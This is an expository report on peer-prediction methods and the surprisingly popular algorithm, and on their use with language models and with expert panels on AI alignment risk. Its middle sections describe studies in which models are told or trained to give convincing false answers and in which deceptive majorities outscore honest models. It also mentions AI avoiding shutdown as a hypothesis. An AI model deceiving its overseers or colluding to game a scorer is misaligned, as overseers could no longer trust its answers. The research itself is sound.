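An organizer could apply the same idea to payments by scoring each expert only against members of the other camp. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, experts then no longer profit from reporting their own camp's usual answer, provided the two camps' usual answers are unrelated. But if the camps always oppose each other, an expert can earn 50 cents per bonus question by reporting the other camp's usual answer without examining anything.

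### Separate predictions for each camp

If the main problem is that experts misjudge the camps' sizes, the organizer can ask them to predict each camp's vote separately. In the art study by Prelec and colleagues, respondents predicted what share of art professionals and what share of students would price a work above $30,000, so people can at least answer such questions.

Suppose again that the camps have 60 and 40 members. Everyone predicts that 95% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller one will vote for A. The smaller camp votes as predicted, but only 85% of the larger camp votes for A, so A gets 55% of the overall vote. If respondents wrongly think the camps are equally large, they predict 52.5% overall, which makes A surprisingly popular. If an organizer instead combines the separate predictions using the real sizes, the overall prediction is 61%, which makes B surprisingly popular.

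The separate figures also show that the surprise comes from the larger camp, where more members than expected have abandoned the camp's position. They may have had evidence strong enough to overcome their loyalty, or they may have heard the same persuasive talk. We can't tell which from the figures.

This remedy requires that the organizer can identify the camps and that members report their membership honestly. Small camps produce noisy results, since one vote in a camp of ten changes an answer's share by ten percentage points. If A is surprisingly popular in one camp and B in the other, the theory provides no rule for choosing between them. Separate predictions also don't help against a shock that moves a whole camp.

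### Asking about the shock

When experts know what the common influence might be, the organizer can ask about it. In the shock example, each expert would vote, predict how the others will vote, and give a probability for each of the four combinations of truth and shock. The organizer can then use the method that Prelec and colleagues devised for coins with several possible biases, with the four combinations in place of the coins.

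A voters give a probability of 15% to the combination in which A is true and the shock favors B, and B voters give it 35%. Each side also expects 30% of the panel to vote the other way, so the predictions cancel out of the formula. The ratio of A votes to B votes under this combination is therefore 15 to 35, which is a 30% vote for A. The same calculation gives 90%, 70% and 10% for the other combinations. If the organizer observes a 30% vote for A, the answer is A, although both the majority and the surprisingly popular answer are B. In this idealized example, the method makes a large panel right every time instead of half the time.

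Chen and colleagues' procedure could also treat the combinations as four possible answers, but the panel would need to hold at least four sufficiently different sets of beliefs. Experts who each receive a single yes-or-no signal hold only two. Chen and colleagues show that three independent signals per expert would generally be enough.

Either way, the experts must agree on what the influence was and how strongly it affects votes. Economists might agree on this for a famous paper that later turned out to contain an error, but they can't for an assumption so widely shared that nobody on the panel thinks to question it.

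## Language models as respondents

Most experiments with human respondents involved few people and few questions. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so an organizer can ask the many similar questions that some peer prediction rules need. A developer can also train a model on a score, making high-scoring answers more likely. People have to understand the rule or trust someone's description of it, which Lehmann considers the main obstacle to using these rules with them. Training a model on the score removes that obstacle. Researchers can also tell some models to lie, so they know which answers are honest.

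Methods that work without ground truth are also needed in practice, because developers usually train models on the judgments of people or other models, and these judges may be unable to check answers to very hard questions. A model trained to satisfy such a judge may learn to mislead it.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a peer prediction mechanism by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question in their own words. A separate and often much smaller model acts as the scorer. To score one participant, Alice, against another, Bob, the procedure is as follows:

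1. The scorer reads three earlier questions with Alice's and Bob's answers, which show how each of them tends to respond.
2. It then reads the new question and Alice's answer to it. The researchers calculate the probability that the scorer gives to Bob's actual answer, word for word.
3. They repeat the calculation without showing the scorer any of Alice's answers.
4. Alice's score is log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).

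Alice earns log 20 = 3.0 if her answer makes the scorer consider Bob's answer 20 times as likely. The scorer compares each participant's answer with all the others this way and never has to decide which answer is correct.

If everyone shares a prior and the scorer's probabilities are accurate, Alice's expected score is the mutual information between her answers and Bob's, which Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanism also rewards. As in that mechanism, distorting answers can't increase the mutual information, so honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. In the equilibrium where every model gives the same empty answer, each model scores zero.

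Qiu and colleagues also use the scores to rank models, which the theorem doesn't justify. If the scorer's probabilities are consistent with one another, Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's by the same factor as Bob's raises the probability of hers. Two participants would then always get the same score, even if one of them lied. The theorem implies that a liar would have scored higher by being honest, but not that honest participants will outscore liars, which has to be tested experimentally.

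### Training a deceptive model to be truthful

The researchers combined existing tests into a set of 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. They used the known answers only to check the results. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior). The researchers instructed one copy to give false but convincing answers. The scorer had only 135 million parameters.

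To test the scores as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Training on another model's direct ratings of each answer worked less well, even when the rating model had 7 billion parameters. However, honest participants were the majority (three of four) in the pool that produced the peer prediction scores.

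In another experiment, honest and deceptive participants were copies of the same model with different instructions. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings were worse than random guesses at identifying the honest ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the scorer's size, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues compare the scorer to a juror. Testimony changes little for a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone, but a weak juror depends on it, so honest and false testimony have very different effects.

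The same trend appeared when participants came from different model families, and when the deceptive participant had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback. But small scorers are not consistently better. In comparisons of an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The highest figure came from a scorer nearly five times the participants' size.

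### Where the scores go wrong

Qiu and colleagues also compared each model's average score in a domain with its accuracy there. The correlation was 0.66 in science and technical domains, and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. Outside these domains it was 0.33. It was about zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

The researchers suspect that participants' priors differ less in technical subjects. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different method. When six models ranked one another's answers, their combined ranking matched human preferences best in mathematics and less well in creative writing.

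Averages over a domain can also hide failures on individual questions. The next table compares how well peer prediction scores and direct ratings by a judge of the same size correlated with whether each answer was correct.

| Parameters of scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
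| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than direct rating with the three smallest models, but worse with the three largest. With the two largest models as scorers, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, but that can't turn a positive correlation negative.

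They recommend choosing a scorer by trying several on a small set of questions with known answers, so in practice the method needs some ground truth. An organizer also has to assume that the scorer that does best on those questions will work on questions nobody can check.

### When liars are in the majority

A participant scores well if its answers help predict the other participants' answers, so lying could in principle raise a participant's score if enough others lied too. Qiu and colleagues tested this with groups of four. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single liar scored lower than the three honest participants. When at least half the group lied, the liars scored higher than the honest participants.

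A scorer with 360 million parameters did better. Honest participants mostly still outscored deceptive ones, although the results varied by subject when three in four participants lied. The researchers also calculated what each participant would have scored by switching between honesty and deception while the others' answers stayed the same. With the small scorer, honesty earned a higher score on average regardless of how many participants lied. Qiu and colleagues have no theoretical guarantee against collusion among participants, which they describe as an open problem.

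Models that are sincerely wrong in the same way could have the same effect. If three models repeat a common misconception with similar reasoning, each of their answers helps the scorer predict the other two, and the one correct answer helps less.

### A theorem for differing priors

The guarantee of honesty assumes a common prior, which is no more realistic for models trained on different data than for people. Qiu and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, in which each participant and scorer draws a prior independently from the same population of priors. The scores use the average of the scorers' probabilities. If the numbers of participants and scorers are both at least

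(16(I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log((I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ),

then with probability 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε by lying alone.

- I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can change the probability of another's.
- L₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about how common an answer is.
- |A| is the number of possible answers.

Suppose a question has four possible answers and I₀ and L₀ are both 1, so that probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 2.7 in each respect. For the gain from lying to stay below 0.1 with 95% probability, the formula requires 320 × log 100, or about 1,470 participants and as many scorers. If an answer can be any text of fewer than 1,024 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller pools may also work, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum. But the theorem doesn't explain the experiments' success,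 since they used only a handful of participants.

The pool of scorers must also be representative. Averaging over many scorers with varied beliefs removes the benefit of a lie aimed at one scorer's peculiar beliefs, but ten models trained on much the same text may not provide that variety.

### Scoring written reviews

Most earlier peer prediction rules needed answers from a short list, because the organizer had to know or estimate how often each pair of answers occurs together. A language model can assign a probability to any text, which extends the same approach to written reviews. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Yuxuan Lu et al., 2024) uses language models this way for academic peer review, and Qiu and colleagues cite it as a predecessor.

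There is a risk that reviewers will score well with little effort. If two reviewers both summarize a manuscript's abstract, each review will help predict the other, even if neither judges the manuscript. An organizer could show the scorer the abstract in both calculations, so that repeating it adds little to a reviewer's score. That would not help with other shared features, such as a conventional complaint about sample size.

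### Labels that predict one another

Mutual prediction can also train a model without any peers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked a model to label thousands of statements true or false, then searched for the set of labels with the highest value of

α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, and α sets the weight of the first term. That term is high when the model can infer each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The second term penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. Without it, the search can give every example the same label, much like an uninformative equilibrium. This almost always happened when the task was choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

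The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, the model labels one more example or reconsiders an earlier label, and the algorithm resolves any contradictions. The algorithm keeps a change that raises the total, and occasionally one that doesn't.

Training on the resulting labels gave 77% accuracy at checking mathematical solutions and 91% at recognizing common misconceptions. Training on correct labels gave 78% and 92%. For choosing the better response, training on the model's own labels gave 68%, compared with 65.5% for human annotators' labels.

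These results show that a model may contain information that is missing from its ordinary answers, but the method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance.

Another concept may also be more prominent than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several label-free methods, including a version of this one that needs less compute, on political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most of the methods sorted the statements by leaning even when the instructions specified accuracy. No method worked reliably on such data, or when nearly all the training examples had the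 same correct label, or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining methods helped only partly.

### Combining answers from several models

The surprisingly popular algorithm needs predictions of how others will vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) calculates these predictions from how often the models agreed in the past, instead of asking the models for them. If two models give the same answer 80% of the time, one model's vote for A implies an 80% chance that the other will vote for A. The researchers also shuffled the answer options so that every option was equally likely beforehand.

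In this setting the surprisingly popular rule does worse than a majority vote. Suppose two models are always right and two guess at random on yes-or-no questions. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at two to two. Because the two accurate models always agree, each one's vote raises the number of votes expected for the correct answer. That number is 2.33, but the correct answer gets only 2 votes, so the rule rejects it.

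Ai and colleagues therefore proposed an inverse rule, which calculates the votes expected if every model had given a different answer. In the example that number is 1.67, so the correct answer wins. They proved that, if errors are conditionally independent, the correct answer's average margin is never smaller under the inverse rule than under majority voting, and never smaller under majority voting than under the surprisingly popular rule.

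This does not refute the original algorithm. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can predict that this particular question will mislead other people. Average agreement over thousands of questions does not show which questions mislead people, and shuffling the options removes any difference in their prior probabilities.

Ai and colleagues also derived the best way to weight models of known accuracy. For a question with K options, a model that is right with probability x should get the weight log((K − 1)x / (1 − x)). On yes-or-no questions, a model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% gets 0.4. When accuracy is unknown, they estimate it from agreement between models. The table shows results for four models from different families.

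| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Estimated weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred response | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are consistent but small. On exam questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17% of the time, the inverse rule 19% and the weighted vote 25%.

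Shared errors also distort the weights. If two models make identical mistakes, they always agree, and a method that assumes independence would estimate from that pair alone that both are always right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

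Newer studies convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent respondents, using the formula from the previous section. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences are related. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. On one dataset, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 91% of them. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would almost never have been wrong. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy between the real panel and an independent one, even when given the correct answers.

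Leading commercial models may be even less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from three companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent judges. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on a mislabeled item. Since the models were marked wrong on only about 8% of items, even a few bad labels could raise the correlation substantially.

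Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent but not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small models that anyone can download. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five small ones raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

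A legal test had a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but that does not show collective knowledge, because at least one of 15 random guesses among four options would be right almost 99% of the time.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 among the forecast errors of three older models on 568 questions whose outcomes are now known. This probably overstates their dependence, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two unrelated forecasters who always gave probabilities near 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

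Spiro also found that the models' biases across five subject areas resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT appeared. Five areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but models trained on human writing could plausibly inherit human errors. If they do, a model's agreement with a human panel is not independent evidence either.

Several models should therefore not count as several independent experts, even if different companies built them. They are more like members of one camp, exposed to the common shocks described in the previous section. An organizer can measure how often they err together on questions with known answers and discount their agreement accordingly. For questions nobody can check, such as those an alignment panel might face, the organizer has to guess whether the same discount applies.

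## Using the methods on disputes about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, including systems that may become more capable than the people who oversee them. Researchers disagree about how hard this is and how much harm failure could cause. Prelec's sample question for the truth serum, whether humanity will survive past 2100, is closely related to this disagreement. Disputes about alignment often involve several questions at once, and the methods suit some of these better than others, so it helps to sort the questions by what could settle them.

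### What could settle a dispute

Some disputes are about forecasts that can eventually be checked. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. The question is clear only because the researchers defined it closely. On June 12, 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. The premises of peer prediction may hold fairly well here, since the panel has hundreds of members, and experts who follow different governments probably have some separate evidence and a similar idea of how regulators behave. But the organizer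 doesn't need peer prediction, because a proper scoring rule can score the forecasts against the outcome.

Other disputes are about scenarios that may never happen. In the same survey, experts estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. For the period up to 2100, the median was 2% if AI progress through 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. At most one of these scenarios will happen, so nobody will observe the outcome of the other, and a catastrophe would make the reward worthless. As with the mask mandate in the first section, the difference between the two forecasts may not measure the effect of speed. An expert who expects rapid progress mainly where governments are careless would give a higher probability for rapid progress even if speed itself did no harm.

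Such questions can be made clear, but the methods' other assumptions are doubtful. Nobody has lived through either scenario, so most experts rely on the same published arguments, and even a large panel may contain few independent views. Experts also don't share a model of what the evidence means. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe on this scale.

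A third group of disputes depends on how experts define contested terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives". Two experts who expect the same behavior from a system could answer differently because only one of them calls that behavior a goal.

CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* describes a case in which respondents understood the same question differently. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, asked people whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Those who agreed tended to mean that the community does little relative to what is morally at stake, while those who disagreed tended to compare the community with the general public, so both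 sides can be right. Applying the surprisingly popular algorithm here would mean comparing votes on one question with predictions about another. There is no point in asking whether the respondents have private evidence or share a model until someone defines the terms.

Finally, some disputes come from different values. CaML also asked whether additional work on s-risks, or risks of astronomical suffering, is more important than additional work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to 5, the public voters averaged −1.2 and a panel of 14 researchers averaged 1.2. Part of this gap may come from factual disagreement about which work would achieve more. But someone who cares most about preventing suffering and someone who cares most about humanity's survival could agree on every fact and still give different answers.

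Whether moral questions have correct answers is disputed. If they don't, respondents have no private evidence about which value is right. The truth serum can still reward them for reporting their own values, as it can for voting intentions, but the surprisingly popular answer would only be the value that is more common than people think. An organizer surveying values also needs a representative sample more than an independent one, and CaML's panel was not representative. Howie Lempel commented that about five of its 14 members seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience.

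### The case for trying

Peer methods are therefore worth considering mainly for counterfactual questions, and for conceptual questions once someone has defined the terms. The alternative on these questions is usually a simple vote or deference to whoever is best known, and both have serious faults.

A majority vote can overrule the few experts who know something that most of the field does not. One of them might work at an AI company and have seen tests of an unreleased model. Another might know that a failure many people fear is easy to prevent. The surprisingly popular algorithm can select such experts' answer even when they are in the minority.

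The truth serum would also give respondents a reason to report unusual views, which people in the field sometimes feel pressure to hide. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled worrying that giving their real probabilities in a 2020 survey would make the community seem weird. The commenter reported them anyway, but had noticed themselves giving lower probabilities than usual in two conversations about how soon transformative AI might arrive.

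The methods also produce a result by the time a decision is due. A government that has to choose a policy this year can't wait until 2100 to find out which advisers were right.

The algorithm can only help if votes and predictions differ, and there is some evidence that they would. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who gave their own views and then estimated the community's. Most thought their colleagues expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) within five years, but did not expect it themselves. They also wrongly thought the community considered safety research incompatible with advancing AI's capabilities. They were much better at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising.

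### The case against

Many of the best-known experts have already taken public positions. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. A panel of such people would resemble the earlier example in which everyone knows how opinions are split, and neither the truth serum nor the surprisingly popular algorithm helps.

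The groups are also small and closely connected. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* named five intellectual clusters in the field besides the one around the effective altruism movement, and thought each had only a few key thinkers. In written answers to AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers described their community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few leaders. A hundred members of such a field may provide only a dozen or so independent judgments.

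Field's survey suggests that experts don't share a model of the evidence either. The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. In one, people tended to think that AIs will be controllable tools, that we can always turn them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. In the other, people expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown.

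An expert who has studied that argument and rejected it may give the same answer as one who has never met it. But the truth serum requires people who agree to draw the same conclusion about their colleagues, and these two would not. An organizer could ask about familiarity with the argument and treat the two experts' answers as different, as in Prelec's art survey. However, the groups quickly become too small. Field's sample, for example, contained only about ten safety researchers. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, so the sample may also be unusual.

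These clusters also make the many-question rules hard to use. A respondent who thinks AIs will be tools will probably also say we can turn them off, so answers to the two questions are not independent. An organizer might write 50 questions about alignment and find that most measure the same difference in outlook.

Reputation can also distort experts' answers, because an expert's public position can affect her funding, employment and influence over laws, which matter far more to her than a survey bonus. Anonymity would protect her from criticism, but she may still want the panel to return a particular answer, and none of the defenses described earlier would reliably stop her from falsifying her predictions of how others will vote to help that answer win.

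Respondents also have to know whose votes they are predicting. CaML's panelists and its public voters disagreed on average about s-risk work, so a correct prediction for one group would have been wrong for the other. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* notes in its introduction that people have very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. Some of those differences may come from private evidence, and others only from different ideas of who belongs to the community.

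These objections rule out relying on the methods to settle a dispute. They apply less strongly to collecting vote predictions to learn about the panel, which takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to accept the algorithm's answer.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest test of peer predictions on such questions is the tournament mentioned in the first section, in which four months of argument changed few minds. It ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants, who were domain experts or superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the four-stage process rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

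Most of the important questions won't resolve for decades, so the organizers used reciprocal scoring. They asked participants to predict each other's forecasts, and experimented with bonuses for those who predicted accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. Karger and colleagues had argued for reciprocal scoring in 2022 on the grounds that, even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be very large.

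The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities for every kind of catastrophe. The scoring could produce this pattern even if they were no better at judging risk. Suppose the typical forecast is 1%, and each participant guesses that it is halfway between 1% and their own forecast. A participant whose own forecast is 1% then guesses exactly right, while one whose forecast is 25% guesses 13%. The first scores higher whether or not 1% is a good estimate of the risk. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range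 forecasts of it.

A surprisingly popular vote picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. Worried experts who overestimate their own side's share would therefore give an advantage to the answer "the risk is low".

The Forecasting Research Institute says that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but that it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's analysis of 38 short-range tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

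Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the scores that language models reached on three benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts did better under the logarithmic rule, with an average score of −1.25 against −2.20 for the superforecasters. But all three benchmarks reflect the same wave of progress, so they are closer to one observation than to three. They also provide little evidence about extinction. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk stood out for their long-range forecasts but not for their short-range ones.

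Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they ran little risk of soon being proved wrong. Participants who commented on the announcement gave other reasons. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the details. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical.

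### An adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with a smaller group and closer contact. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking by text and video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

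At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. This small change came partly from events outside the project. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

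Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed about much of the future. The skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% probability to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the concerned gave 40%. But the skeptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

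Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. In terms of the surprisingly popular algorithm, the two groups lacked a shared model of how evidence bears on the answer. An organizer could have collected their votes and predictions in an hour, but these would not have shown which starting point was better.

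For each group, one of the most informative future events was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. This is sensible, but it means an expert's vote may reflect what her colleagues think as much as what she has found out herself.

### Newer panels

The institute's current project is much larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces monthly surveys in which 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, forecast the capabilities, adoption and effects of AI. Many of the same people answer repeatedly, so the organizers can see how opinions change as events unfold.

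*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the summer 2025 and spring 2026 surveys. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them shrank from 0.36 to 0.17.

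The two groups thus moved closer together in nine months without an organized debate, probably because they had watched the same technology advance. This gives some hope that events can narrow disputes when arguments can't. But the question was how important AI will be, and recent progress is better evidence about that than about whether AI will remain under control. The shared reaction to the news could also be a common shock, which can bring views together without making them more accurate.

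The spring survey dealt with a contested term in an unusual way. The organizers defined AGI in detail, with requirements for performance and cost, and then asked for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median expert said 80%. The organizers can eventually score these forecasts, but only against the opinion of a future panel. A forecaster who expects the panel to declare AGI too early would score best by predicting that declaration, even while believing it to be wrong.

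*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The experts judged that, if society takes pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, all 24 risks are more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, and five of them more than 10% likely. The summaries may help experts notice evidence they had missed, but experts also learn from them how their colleagues answered, so an organizer who wants to use vote predictions should collect them before showing the first summary.

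None of these projects compared the votes on an alignment question with respondents' predictions of those votes, and nobody appears to have published a surprisingly popular analysis of such a question. AE Studio's survey came closest, but its respondents predicted the community's view on a five-point scale of agreement, and those answers can't be converted into percentages. Someone who expected the community to "somewhat agree" might have meant that 55% would agree or that nearly everyone would agree mildly. *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, a forum post from 2021, invited readers to give their own answers and guess the average answer of a survey's respondents. The readers were predicting the answers of a different group, so their responses don't allow the comparison either.

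In AE Studio's results, most researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought that their colleagues did, so such an analysis would probably have found that "not within five years" was both the majority's answer and the surprisingly popular one. This would not show that the answer is right, because researchers who expect AGI soon may write about it more often, which would lead everyone to overestimate their numbers.

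### A panel of 40

In an invented example, 40 experts vote on whether a proposed safety test would catch a dangerous model before its release. They belong to two camps, of 24 and 16 members, and each expert also predicts how each camp will vote.

| | Members | Predicted yes vote | Actual yes vote | Members who voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger camp | 24 | 85% | 75% | 18 |
| Smaller camp | 16 | 15% | 25% | 4 |
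| Whole panel | 40 | 57% | 55% | 22 |

"Yes" has a majority, but 55% is less than the predicted 57%, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no".

This result depends on the sizes of the camps. If each had 20 members and the same percentages, the predicted and actual yes votes would both be 50%, a tie. If the sizes were reversed, the actual yes vote would be 45% and the predicted one 43%, so "yes" would win. In each camp, the share of members who voted against their camp's view was ten percentage points higher than predicted, so the algorithm picks the smaller camp's answer, whichever camp that is. An organizer could change the answer by inviting a few more people from one camp, even if the evidence stayed the same.

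The margin is also so small that if one more person had voted yes, the share would have been 57.5% and "yes" would have won. Across repeated samples of experts with the same tendencies, the yes share would typically vary by about seven percentage points, more than three times the margin.

The more useful finding is that both camps are less united than the panel believed. The predictions implied that six of the 40 experts would vote against their camp, and ten did. Even that could be luck, since ten or more would do so about 7% of the time if each expert independently had a 15% chance of voting against their camp. But the organizer has a reason to talk to those ten. The six in the larger camp who doubt the test may know of a way to evade it, and the four in the smaller camp may have seen it work.

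Publishing the figures could also help. An expert who thought only 15% of her camp shared her doubts may speak more freely when she learns that 25% do. The organizer should ask experts for their reasons first, though, because an expert who has seen the figures may adjust her explanation to fit them.

### Splitting a dispute into checkable parts

The usual alternative to a vote is to look for smaller questions whose answers will become known. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their participants to find *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and were likely to change people's estimates of the risk. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about the risk if it did or didn't happen.

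To illustrate how informative a good crux is, the researchers describe a concerned participant who gives catastrophe a 25% probability and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 25%, as it must be if her beliefs are consistent. So there is an 80% chance that the answer will move her estimate by less than five points. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was roughly this informative or better.

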